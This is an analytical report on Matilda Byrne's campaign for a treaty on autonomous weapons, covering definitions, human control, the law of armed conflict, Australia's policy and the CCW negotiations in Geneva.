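# Matilda Byrne's case for an international treaty on autonomous weapons

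## Who Matilda Byrne is and which weapons the campaign opposes

Matilda Byrne is the national coordinator of the Australian Stop Killer Robots campaign and a sessional academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, specialising in international relations, global security and multilateralism. Byrne wants governments to negotiate a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the use of the rest. Autonomous weapons are those that, once activated, use sensor data to select targets and apply force to them, without a person choosing the specific target, time and place. Governments have discussed these weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014 but have not yet agreed on a treaty. Most of Byrne's writing addresses Australia, which has taken part in those talks while maintaining that existing law is enough.

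The campaign is based at SafeGround, a volunteer-run non-profit that began in the early 1990s as the Australian network of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. According to SafeGround's *Who We Are*, the network supported the treaty processes behind the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and took its present name in 2013. Byrne joined SafeGround's committee in 2015. At the start of 2019, SafeGround took on leadership of the Australian effort against autonomous weapons and appointed Byrne to coordinate it, according to its profile *Matilda Byrne*.

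SafeGround is a member of the global Stop Killer Robots coalition, which formed in October 2012 and launched publicly the next year. The coalition has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, according to its *About Us* page. It tells applicants that any non-governmental organisation can join for free if it endorses the call to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons and accepts a code of conduct. Twelve organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International but not SafeGround, sit on the steering committee that takes the main decisions. Byrne therefore shares the coalition's central demand and leads its Australian campaign, but the coalition's policy papers are not Byrne's own.

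### Byrne's texts from 2019 to 2026

In a short early post, *SafeGround joins Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2019), Byrne asked for a treaty banning the development and deployment of these weapons before they arrived. Sarah Caldwell (2020) made the same case in *Australia Out of the Loop*, a report of more than fifty pages that Byrne edited and the international campaign helped to fund. Caldwell examined Australia's defence projects, arms companies and university partnerships, and called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The report is good evidence of what the Australian campaign thought in 2020, though the wording is Caldwell's rather than Byrne's.

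John Rodsted interviewed Byrne in 2020 for *Stay in Command*, the SafeGround podcast series he hosted. The transcript, SafeGround's *Matilda Byrne on Australia's position on Killer Robots*, is undated, but the episode's listing, Rodsted's *Matilda Byrne on Australia and Killer Robots* (2020), gives the date as 24 September 2020.

By June 2021 the demand had changed. In *Australia Drags its Feet on Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, Byrne (2021) asked for a treaty that combines prohibitions with positive obligations, which require states to do something, such as keep a weapon under human control. The same post still uses the word "ban", so this looks more like a refinement than a change of mind. It is still a real change, because a treaty that regulates some uses of autonomy leaves those uses legal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law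 of armed conflict, has a similar position. In an advocacy paper from August, the ICRC (2026) says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons and asks for rules against the most unacceptable ones.

Two articles followed in 2023. The Australian Institute of International Affairs published *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons* around July, and the news site Declassified Australia published *Killing by Algorithm* in August. In June 2024 Byrne wrote *Australia Pushes Ahead in the AI Arms Race* for Declassified Australia, and in August a University of Melbourne policy brief, *Autonomous Weapons Must Be Controlled Urgently*. In *Taking Action to Stop Killer Robots*, published in December 2024, Byrne named two classes of weapon to prohibit: those that target people, and those that nobody can use with meaningful human control.

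The most recent of these texts is *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*, which Declassified Australia published on 3 February 2026 and Consortium News reprinted as *Red Lines & AI Warfare*. It starts from a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2025, in which the Australian foreign minister, Penny Wong, said that life-and-death decisions must never be delegated to machines. Byrne complains that Australia has no policy to match. A few months later, *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), in the defence journal The Strategist, similarly argued that Australia now pays for AI across almost every line of its defence budget without governing it to the same extent.

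Byrne has objected throughout to letting machines make the decision to kill, and has consistently demanded binding law. Apart from the switch to a two-part treaty, her case has changed from mostly warning in 2019 and 2020 about weapons that might come to using examples from Ukraine and Gaza by 2024.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Byrne defines autonomous weapons by what campaigners and diplomats call the critical functions, which the 2023 article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs lists as identifying, selecting and attacking targets. An aircraft that steers itself while a person picks its targets is not an autonomous weapon in this sense. Autonomous flight alone therefore doesn't put the Ghost Bat, which Boeing is developing with the Royal Australian Air Force, in this category, though Byrne mentions the aircraft often and with suspicion.

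Small armed aircraft show the difference most clearly. The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches the camera feed, steers, picks the target and attacks. Most of the drones over Ukraine were remotely piloted when Byrne wrote about them in June 2024. A loitering munition is a flying bomb that waits in the air over an area until it has something to hit. The Owl, which two companies developed in Australia, can travel 200 kilometres and loiter for 30 minutes, according to Byrne. If its operator looks at the feed and marks one particular truck, a human has chosen the target, however much the software helps the munition reach it.

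An autonomous weapon attacks without a person choosing the specific target. The operator sends it into an area with a stored description of the kinds of thing it may attack, and it strikes when its sensor readings match. Byrne gives heat imprint, facial recognition and acoustic signature as examples of such readings. A spokesperson for the company behind the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, said it could identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object in this way. The same drone could presumably fly with an operator choosing each target, so whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how it is used as well as on which model it is.

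The sources differ on whether such weapons are already in service. Byrne wrote in 2024 that using the Saker Scout autonomously "would be" the start of autonomous weapons use. The February 2026 article still describes warfare as increasingly autonomous, and quotes the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as saying that full autonomy is a matter of time. Yet Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, also from 2026, says autonomous weapons are causing casualties in the war in Ukraine every day. Differing definitions probably explain some of this gap, since writers may disagree on whether a drone that takes over in the last seconds of its flight counts as autonomous.

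An Australian parliamentary subcommittee noted in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* that there is no internationally agreed definition. The Australian Army's framework has four levels: remote operated; automatic, with a human in the loop; autonomic, with a human supervising; and autonomous, where a human starts the process and the system then acts independently. The Australian Human Rights Commission told the subcommittee that most lethal autonomous weapons are not fully autonomous at present, because somebody switches them on. Switching them on makes no difference under Byrne's definition, which depends on whether a person decided when, and against what, the weapon would use force. Arguably, a supervisor who merely failed to press the stop button did not decide this.

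Byrne's wording also varies slightly. In June 2024 she defined autonomous weapons by their use of sensor data and did not mention AI, but in December 2024 she said they "use artificial intelligence" to select their targets. The difference matters because the June definition includes much simpler devices than the phrase "killer robots" suggests, such as an old-fashioned landmine, which goes off in response to a sensor but has no AI.

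Byrne writes about Lavender and the Gospel, the Israeli systems that generated lists of targets in Gaza, alongside the drones. Strictly, these systems fall outside the definition because they propose targets but do not fire. They are still relevant to the argument because it also concerns how much a human decision is worth when a machine has prepared it.

### Human control and the law of armed conflict

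The campaign wants every use of force to remain under "meaningful human control", which means that people have enough understanding of the target and its surroundings, enough judgment, and enough ability to intervene. How much is enough remains in dispute. In *Killing by Algorithm*, Byrne asks for operators who can understand and evaluate the environment, and suggests limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate. The United States uses a looser standard. Its policy, quoted in an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". General Angus Campbell, then head of the Australian Defence Force, told a Senate hearing in October 2019 that there was no one answer to where the human is in the system. Byrne took this as a way of keeping options open. She may be right, but he may also have meant that different weapons need different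 arrangements.

Putting a person in the process does not guarantee control. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets at a glance would technically comply with many policies. The research organisation RAND warned the parliamentary subcommittee about automation bias, the tendency of people, even trained and experienced ones, to trust a mature technology over their own judgment. For this reason the Human Rights Commission asked for an *informed* human in the loop.

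Autonomous weapons do not operate in a legal vacuum. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to every weapon, and most of the debate concerns its rules on the conduct of attacks:

- Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
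- Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what they reasonably can to spare civilians, which may mean checking the target again or calling the attack off.

In the 2020 interview, Byrne argued that a machine could not apply these rules. If a child in the street picks up a gun for two seconds out of curiosity, a soldier can see that the child is not a combatant, but a system that has learned to associate guns with fighters may not. If engineers train the system never to fire on a red cross, an armed group can paint one on its van. In Byrne's view, proportionality is even harder to judge because it requires knowing about the whole conflict and weighing values that nobody can quantify.

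Byrne makes two claims without separating them. The first is that machines cannot recognise a civilian or understand a situation. That was a forecast about technology, made in 2020, and better technology could prove it wrong. The second is that only a human being can weigh a human life against a military gain, however well a machine performs. The Human Rights Commission took this second view before the subcommittee, arguing that AI cannot understand the intrinsic value of life and that no future development would change this. If that is right, test results are irrelevant. An obvious reply is that the rules bind commanders, who might comply by using such a weapon only where civilians are very unlikely to be. Byrne seems to accept something like this, at least for some weapons, in proposing limits on time and area.

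### The harms Byrne names

In the interview, Byrne said that delegating life-and-death decisions to a machine was among the most compelling objections. Caldwell put this moral claim in its strictest form in 2020, arguing that even a machine that made ethical judgments would violate human dignity if it decided to kill. That objection does not depend on how often the machine errs. Australia's defence department maintains that autonomous weapons could save lives, and if it is correct, anyone who holds the strict view must be willing to forgo saving them.

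Byrne and the coalition use "digital dehumanisation" to mean reducing people to data points and then making automated decisions about them that can harm them. Their objection to this is also mostly moral. It has to rest on the absence of a person who looks at the data and decides, not just on the use of data, because a drone pilot watching a thermal camera also sees a person as a warm shape on a screen. Whether automated decisions lead to worse treatment of people is a separate question that evidence could settle.

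Biased or mistaken identification is the easiest item on the list to test. Byrne warned in 2026 that autonomous weapons would worsen racial, gender and other bias, and the 2021 post also mentions machine error and the "black box" problem, which is that people often cannot tell how an AI system reached its output. One could measure how often a targeting system misidentifies people, whether it does so more often for some groups, and how soldiers perform under the same conditions. The comparison with soldiers matters most, since people also shoot the wrong target. Byrne argues from examples and from the general record of algorithms, and the articles do not report such measurements for weapons.

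On escalation, Byrne argued in 2020 that armed forces want machines because they react faster than people, and that once both sides have them, human reaction times no longer limit the pace of fighting. Rodsted brought up Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. An unsigned SafeGround post, *Australia’s Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* (2021), adds that the unlimited introduction of such weapons would make political instability more likely. These are different predictions. Observers could document faster fighting within a war, but it is much harder to test whether machines would start or widen one without an actual war, although war games and near misses provide some evidence. Byrne's 2026 evidence for greater speed and scale comes from the target lists in Gaza, where people still carried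 out the attacks, so it supports the worry about autonomous weapons only by analogy.

Byrne's other fears include hacking and governments using these weapons against their own people. Unlike a soldier, a machine has no conscience that might lead it to refuse to fire on a crowd of protesters.

Accountability is partly a legal question and partly a moral one. On the legal side, Caldwell explained that a war crime generally requires a guilty mind as well as a criminal act, and a machine has no mind. A commander is liable only with some knowledge of the crime, and may have had no way to foresee what the weapon would do. The programmer may be even further removed from the crime. Rain Liivoja, a professor of law at the University of Queensland, conceded to the parliamentary subcommittee that there might be no individual with the intent that criminal law requires, but said the state that chose to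 use the weapon would still be responsible. The subcommittee agreed. This is a fair answer to the objection that nobody would be answerable, but it is less satisfying to someone who thinks a particular person should stand trial when a weapon kills civilians unlawfully. Byrne was similarly unimpressed when the defence department responded to questions about human control by saying that the chain of command retains accountability.

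## What the proposed treaty would prohibit and require

In a June 2021 post, Byrne called a treaty of prohibitions and positive obligations the only adequate response to autonomous weapons, but did not detail its clauses. SafeGround's primer *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) divides the treaty into a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, bans on two classes of autonomous weapon, and positive obligations for all other autonomous weapons.

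SafeGround's design comes from the Stop Killer Robots coalition, which published it in November 2019 in a paper prepared by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) explains the reasoning behind it. Bonnie Docherty, the lead writer of that report, worked for both Human Rights Watch and the clinic. Byrne's role has been to argue for the design in Australia.

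### What each part adds

The general duty is the broadest part of the treaty. It governs what armed forces do, whatever machine they use, so the drafters don't have to predict every future weapon. Because human rights law also uses the term "use of force", the duty would bind police as well as soldiers. Human Rights Watch also meant it to cover the algorithms that armed forces use anywhere in the targeting process. The bans and positive obligations apply only to autonomous weapons, so they would not cover Lavender and the Gospel, the Israeli target-listing systems. But an officer who approved names from such a list after a few seconds' thought might still breach the general duty.

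The duty to maintain meaningful human control would, on its own, let each government decide what counts as meaningful. The treaty would remove some of that discretion by banning states from developing, producing or using autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can use with meaningful human control.

The ban on targeting people is based on human dignity and the risk of biased data. Better sensors would address only the risk of biased data. SafeGround gives two examples of weapons that nobody can control: systems whose location and duration of operation nobody can limit, and systems whose triggering conditions nobody can predict or understand. The second group would include a weapon whose machine-learning software produces results that nobody can explain.

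Human Rights Watch argues that outright bans are easier to monitor than rules on use, and that they create a stigma that can influence even states outside the treaty. One precedent it cites is the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which governments adopted before any army had used such weapons. Surgeons and armed forces continued to use other lasers. Human Rights Watch concedes that the parallel is imperfect, because blinding lasers are a much narrower class of weapon. An autonomous weapon may also be harder to recognise, since new software could turn a munition that targets vehicles into one that targets people.

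The positive obligations deal with autonomous weapons that remain legal. Human Rights Watch groups the things that make for human control under three headings:

- Decision-making: the operator understands the surroundings and how the system works, including what it might identify as a target, and has time to deliberate.
- Technology: the system is predictable and reliable, passes relevant information to the operator, and lets a person intervene after activation.
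- Operation: there are limits on the types of target, the area, the duration, and the time between a person's legal assessment and the strike.

Human Rights Watch says none of these is enough by itself. A treaty with only bans would add no new rules for ship-mounted guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, or for a munition that searches for tanks. With the positive obligations, such weapons would stay legal, but only under certain conditions. Neither Human Rights Watch nor SafeGround gives numerical limits for those conditions, so negotiators would still have to decide the maximum area and search time.

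### One munition put to four uses

A state that has joined a treaty based on SafeGround's design might own a loitering munition with a camera, a radio link and software that recognises targets.

| Hypothetical use | General duty | Bans | Positive obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator marks one truck and the munition strikes it | Applies | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| The munition strikes any vehicle that matches a stored profile, in a small area, for 20 minutes | Applies | Probably do not apply | Apply |
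| The munition strikes people who match a profile | Breached | Forbid it | Not needed |
| A swarm of the munitions searches with no limit of area or time | Probably breached | Forbid it if nobody can set limits | Breached if the commander could have set limits |

The marked truck is the easiest case because it falls outside Byrne's definition. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, likewise excludes weapons that only lock on to a target defined beforehand. But suppose the truck passes behind a building, the radio link drops, and the software picks up a similar truck on the other side that the operator didn't choose. A treaty would need to settle whether the munition had by then become an autonomous weapon.

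The 20-minute search clearly involves an autonomous weapon. Its targets are vehicles, so the ban on targeting people probably does not apply, though SafeGround does not say how to treat a vehicle with people inside. The positive obligations call for limits on area and time like these, but whether the limits are tight enough depends on the place. The ICRC argues that existing law already requires a commander to judge in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period. That may be feasible for 20 minutes in an empty desert, but probably not on the edge of a town, where an ambulance or a school bus could arrive during the search.

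SafeGround's proposed treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons from targeting people, even if the target profile describes armed soldiers and the software never makes a mistake. This ban is difficult to apply to a munition that might carry a vehicle profile one day and a human profile the next. Human Rights Watch aimed the bans at weapons that are unacceptable by their nature, however they are used. On a strict reading, a munition with interchangeable profiles could therefore remain legal to own, and the general duty would have to cover its use against people.

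Byrne wrote in Declassified Australia in 2023 that operators would find it difficult to control a swarm adequately without limits on its area and duration. The treaty would ban states from building a swarm whose software offers no way to set these limits. If the software allows limits but the commander does not set them, the swarm is legal but the commander has broken the rules on its use. Because every flying munition eventually runs out of power, the treaty would have to make clear that this does not count as a limit on duration.

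### The Red Cross's tighter rules on targets

Like the coalition, the ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed wording to add to the draft elements under discussion in Geneva. One clause would forbid autonomous weapons "designed or used" so that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers them, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. Because the clause covers use as well as design, it would apply to a munition that can switch target profiles.

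The other clause would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. Under this clause, the weapon in the 20-minute search could attack tanks but not buses or borrowed pickups, even if the search were shorter. Human Rights Watch lists limits on types of target only as an option for states. The ICRC's position paper also proposes confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

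SafeGround and Human Rights Watch justify the ban on targeting people primarily on grounds of dignity. The ICRC also has ethical concerns, but its working paper argues mostly from the law. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not risk serious violations against civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters. This legal argument is easier to make to a government that rejects talk of moral red lines, but it is more vulnerable to improvements in technology, since a machine that reliably recognised surrender would weaken it.

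The ICRC asks for less than the coalition in one respect, because its position paper leaves out computer systems that help people make targeting decisions. The coalition's general duty could cover these systems, so its version is more useful if the main worry is Lavender, which is one of them.

### Australia's case that existing law is enough

Australia has opposed a new treaty for years, though its reasons have shifted somewhat. Before the 2019 talks, the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva called a ban premature in *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* because states had no agreed definition and no broad understanding of the technology. It added that uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility. If so, Australia would probably lose very little by banning them, although it could still object that a loosely drafted ban might also cover useful weapons.

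The defence department has since put more weight on existing law. It told an Australian parliamentary subcommittee that international law already regulates the development, acquisition, deployment and use of autonomous weapons. In particular, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The department said it would not deploy any weapon that Australia could not use lawfully. Rain Liivoja, the law professor, called existing law a sufficient foundation but added that many rules might need fresh interpretation. The subcommittee sided with the department.

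Supporters of the status quo have a reasonable position. Even the ICRC accepts that existing law prohibits some autonomous weapons altogether. Supporters also point out that guided weapons usually endanger fewer civilians than unguided ones, and they fear that a treaty would stigmatise a technology that could make attacks more precise.

Australia also has its own account of human control, the "System of Control", which it presented to the Geneva talks in 2019. Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, explains it with the example of a soldier's rifle, whose use people control at many points before anyone pulls the trigger. The government decides to buy the rifle, testers check how it performs, lawyers confirm that its expected use is legal, instructors train the soldier, and commanders set rules for when to fire.

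For autonomous weapons, the system has nine stages, from government strategy through testing, legal review, rules of engagement and targeting directives to evaluation after the action. On this view, a weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, if the earlier controls were good enough. For example, a programmer might block strikes in conditions where nobody could properly assess the harm to civilians.

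Sanders, who served for decades as a signals and legal officer in the Australian Army, thinks the approach is useful but unfinished. Australia has not specified how well a machine must perform to pass legal review, or which legal judgments depend so heavily on context that a person must make them at the time. Spreading control over nine stages also spreads responsibility, so each official may assume that someone else has checked the law.

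In March 2026, Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported the release of a new military AI policy. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires that AI use be lawful, follow a set of principles, and have controls proportionate to the risk. An identifiable "Accountable Officer" must answer for each AI capability at every stage of its life and document its risks and limitations before handing it to the next officer. Staff must seek legal advice as early as possible when they study, develop or acquire AI for a weapon.

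Parts of this policy resemble the coalition's positive obligations. The department wants AI to be explainable and reliable, and users to have training that matches the risk. But the policy doesn't prohibit any class of autonomous weapon or limit targets, area or duration. It lists human-in-the-loop control and "machine-machine teaming" among the possible arrangements, and makes the Accountable Officer responsible for ensuring that a suitable one applies. If the department's lawyers found the hypothetical hunt for people lawful, no specific rule in the policy would forbid it. The department can also revise the policy as technology and government priorities change, which it could not do with a treaty.

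An article on The Cove calls it the right policy, but repeats a criticism that it gives little detail on implementation. The armed forces are still reviewing the targeting doctrine that would turn the policy's principles into instructions for commanders.

### Byrne's replies

In the 2023 article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Byrne replies that nobody had conceived of autonomy in weapons when states wrote the existing rules, so new law must deal with human control explicitly. She also criticises the System of Control for having no specific requirements for autonomous functions. This is slightly unfair, because Australia explained the framework with autonomous weapons in mind. But Sanders, who does not campaign against these weapons, makes close to the same criticism about missing standards.

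Byrne repeated the complaint in February 2026, a month before the new policy came out, and added that Defence had not formally adopted an ethical AI checklist. The policy partly addresses this by making ethical principles binding on the department, but it does not meet her demand that the government recognise autonomous weapons that target people as unacceptable.

Relying on weapons reviews has a further weakness. The Human Rights Commission told the Parliament of Australia subcommittee that no mechanism makes a state conduct an Article 36 review and that states need not disclose the result. Trumbull (2024), in *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons*, adds that very few states conduct reviews. The United States, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Israel have not joined the protocol that requires them, though the United States conducts them as a matter of policy. So even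 excellent Australian reviews show little about what happens elsewhere. Byrne's 2021 post quoted the Australian MP Andrew Leigh making a similar point, that governments should write rules on the assumption that the worst actors will use the weapons.

Yet Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, would prefer a different treaty from Byrne's. It would be built around mandatory weapons reviews, testing and training, and might include some duty of human control or judgment to satisfy the majority of states. Many kinds of weapon can be autonomous to different degrees, which makes it hard to define a class to ban. A weapon that cannot always tell a military object from a civilian one may still be lawful in a place with few civilians. Trumbull also reports the American objection that "meaningful human control" is too vague, and notes that arguably nobody controls an anti-vehicle mine once it is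 in the ground. But he acknowledges that vagueness alone is a weak objection, because existing law also uses imprecise phrases such as "all feasible precautions".

A treaty that only set procedures for reviewing, testing and training with autonomous weapons would close the gap in weapons reviews. It would not satisfy Byrne, because a state could follow those procedures and then use a weapon that targets people. A ban on targeting people would prohibit that use, which neither existing law nor a procedural treaty does.

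Byrne also holds the Australian government to what Foreign Minister Penny Wong said about life-and-death decisions in her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025). Wong made the remarks after warning about AI in nuclear weapons and unmanned systems, and then called on states to set rules and establish norms. Byrne treats Australia's conduct in the 2026 talks as a test of whether the government meant what Wong said.

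Taken literally, Wong's rule against delegating such decisions to machines is hard to reconcile with a framework that would permit lethal strikes without human intervention after deployment. Defence officials might reply that the person who deploys the weapon has made the decision. But Wong did not ask for a treaty, and rules and norms need not be binding. The speech gives Byrne a good argument for a clear Australian policy on autonomous weapons, but it is weak evidence that Australia has committed itself to new international law.

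Byrne's more practical argument is that a treaty would benefit the members of AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, by giving them shared requirements. All three countries reject a new treaty, but they develop and test autonomous systems together, and each may interpret the law of armed conflict differently while working on the same weapon. In a 2024 exercise, they tried out Australian-made equipment including an OWL loitering munition and the Ghost Shark submarine.

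In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic list differing legal requirements and assurance standards among the challenges of developing military AI with allies. But a treaty produces shared rules only among the states that join it. If Australia joined and the United States did not, the differences would grow, and Trumbull warns of this kind of trouble in joint operations. Australia has accepted such a difference before, when it joined the Mine Ban Treaty without the United States. A 2021 post by Angus McNabb and SafeGround argued instead that Australia should assert its own policy because AUKUS ties it to American and British aims, an argument that holds even if the United States never signs the treaty.

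### Doubts about a human in the loop

In Sian Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, Deane-Peter Baker, a professor of ethics at the University of New South Wales, questions whether human involvement achieves as much as people hope. He told Powell that keeping a human in the loop requires a reliable communications link, and that armed forces with such a link might as well use a remotely piloted weapon. He added that, given automation bias, nobody really knows whether a human in the loop improves outcomes.

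His point about communications counts mainly against one positive obligation, the requirement that operators be able to intervene after activation. If an enemy jams the radio, the operator cannot call off the 20-minute search. The ICRC's demand for supervision and timely intervention has the same problem, which may be why the ICRC also asks that weapons destroy or neutralise themselves where necessary. Limits on area, duration and type of target are less vulnerable to jamming, because the operator can set them before launch and the munition can operate within them without a radio link.

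Automation bias is a wider problem because it affects the general duty whenever a state claims to meet that duty by having someone approve a machine's choices. Human Rights Watch tries to address this by requiring understanding and time to deliberate, but experiments would be needed to show whether these requirements would change operators' decisions.

Baker's doubts do not affect the ban on targeting people, which would apply with or without a working link. The proposed treaty also would not require a human in the loop for every strike, since it would allow some autonomous attacks on vehicles. Powell also quotes Baker as saying that the commander decides what is ethically appropriate, and that the question is whether the weapon can operate in accordance with that decision. A weapon whose behavior nobody can predict would fail this test too, so he and Byrne may disagree less than they seem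 to about banning unpredictable weapons.

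## The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. The CCW is a framework treaty whose main text contains general provisions, while separate protocols restrict particular weapons. It has five protocols, including one on blinding lasers and one on explosive remnants of war (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth, and the first since 2003. Protocols bind only the member states that accept them, so a government that objects to a new one can stay out of it. If the government blocks the protocol instead, it stops other countries from adopting it under the CCW.

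The 128 member states meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. In 2013 they agreed to an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the discussions began the next year. The Fifth Review Conference established the present Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). The Group is open to any member state but cannot make law. It works to a mandate, a written instruction on what to discuss and for how long, and reports to the member states, who decide what happens next.

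Both the Group and the member states decide by consensus. A proposal passes if nobody objects when the chair asks whether the room agrees. A state that dislikes a proposal can let it through by staying silent, but one formal objection blocks it, even if 127 states are in favour. Singapore's delegate gave a common defence of this rule at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing these weapons stayed out of it.

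### Byrne's part in the talks

Byrne is known to have engaged with the Group only through commentary from Australia and campaigning aimed at Australian policymakers. In the 2021 post, she said the campaign was urging Australia to support negotiations, and promised further commentary on Australia's written contributions to the Group. She was also troubled by a remark, in the summary of a roundtable held that March at the Australian National University, that with future weapons there may be "broad comfort in the use of an ethical system". Officials, military officers, companies and campaigners had attended the roundtable.

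Other people have spoken for the global coalition in Geneva. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, delivered a statement to the Group in March 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Elizabeth Minor delivered another that September (Stop Killer Robots, *Box I*, 2025), and Lauren Barnard spoke in March 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). No statement to the Group by Byrne is known, and it is unclear whether she has attended its sessions.

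### Byrne's complaints about 2021 to 2023

In June 2021, Byrne wrote that the Group was working towards recommending a "normative and operational framework" by the end of the year, a diplomatic term for some combination of rules and practical measures that might or might not be binding. The pandemic had already disrupted the timetable, with an informal online exchange of views replacing the June session. The next formal session was due in August. In December, just before the Sixth Review Conference, SafeGround was still calling on Australia to review its position.

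The year ended without a recommended framework. In November 2022 the member states were still asking the Group to work out possible measures for one, according to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2023*. The lost meetings probably explain some of the delay.

Two years later, in the 2023 article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Byrne wrote that a handful of militarised states, "most notably Russia", had kept the Group from getting beyond discussion by using the consensus rules to prevent any outcome. The UN record partly supports this. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022) reported that it met for two weeks in 2022 but held three of the first five days in an informal format. That is consistent with procedural trouble but does not show who caused it.

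The Group did, however, produce some outcomes. In 2022 it adopted a report stating that a state bears international responsibility for every wrongful act involving these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS concludes 2022 work*. In May 2023 it adopted another, stating that nobody must use a weapon that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict (Robotic Warfare Blog, 2023). These conclusions mostly restate existing law, so Byrne was right that the Group had not moved on to negotiating new rules. It would have been more accurate for her to say that the objectors had kept the results weak.

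Byrne's article was fairer to Australia than its title, which accuses the country of lagging. She said Australia had acted more constructively in the Group that year and had endorsed possible measures for the design and use of autonomous weapons. But Australia insisted that these must not amount to legal requirements.

A few months after the article, in November 2023, the member states gave the Group a more ambitious mandate, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words allowed the states to agree on the mandate and put off their main disagreement for three years, because supporters of a treaty could read "instrument" as a protocol and opponents could read it as voluntary guidelines.

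### Australia and the 44-state paper

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the Group under this mandate. In 2024 he combined the states' proposals into a draft, known as the rolling text, which he kept revising. In September 2025, Brazil read a statement from 42 countries calling the text unfinished but a sufficient basis for negotiations. Two more countries had joined by November, when the statement went to the annual meeting of member states as a working paper. According to Stop Killer Robots, its supporters included both states that had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons and countries that such weapons might harm most.

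Australia did not endorse the paper, though a month earlier it had told the UN General Assembly that it wanted to work with others to "contemplate next steps" for the Group. It had also joined states insisting that any negotiations take place within the CCW. In *Red Lines & AI Warfare* (February 2026), Byrne called Australia's claim to support progress empty. She argued that a government cannot reasonably insist on one forum and then hold back when other countries try to start negotiating there.

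Australia described its own conduct differently. In May 2025 its diplomat Sean Minehan, speaking for 21 states, including Australia, called the chair's account of progress promising, according to the Australian Mission to the United Nations (2025). In a working paper that November, Australia (2025) said it remained convinced that the CCW was equipped to deal with new weapons technologies, and promised to do its utmost for a successful outcome in the Group. It also demanded an end to the "obstructionist tactics" that had prevented formal debate, but did not name the country responsible or mention starting negotiations.

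The November 2025 meeting left almost no chance to argue about the matter. It lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. The Group still had ten days of meetings to come in 2026, so Australia could consistently have held that the experts should finish the text before anyone decided whether to negotiate from it. Declining to sign a paper is also much milder than blocking a meeting. But Byrne's complaint became harder to answer once the Group had finished in September 2026.

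### The quarrel over observers

Australia and the campaigners agree on one procedural question, the role of observers. The ICRC and non-governmental organisations take part in CCW meetings as observers, so they can speak and submit papers but cannot block a decision. In a joint paper from November 2025, Australia (2025) and other states backed the full participation of all observers.

Russia wants tighter limits on observers. It has disputed the relevant chapter of the rules of procedure since 2023, saying that some observers use meetings to make politicised accusations against member states. On the first day of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, the chair asked delegations to confirm the rules, which is usually a formality. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), Russia agreed on the condition that non-governmental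 organisations speak only on their specialities and not accuse any state. If they ignored this, Russia would treat the confirmation as void. The chair, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, took note and confirmed the rules.

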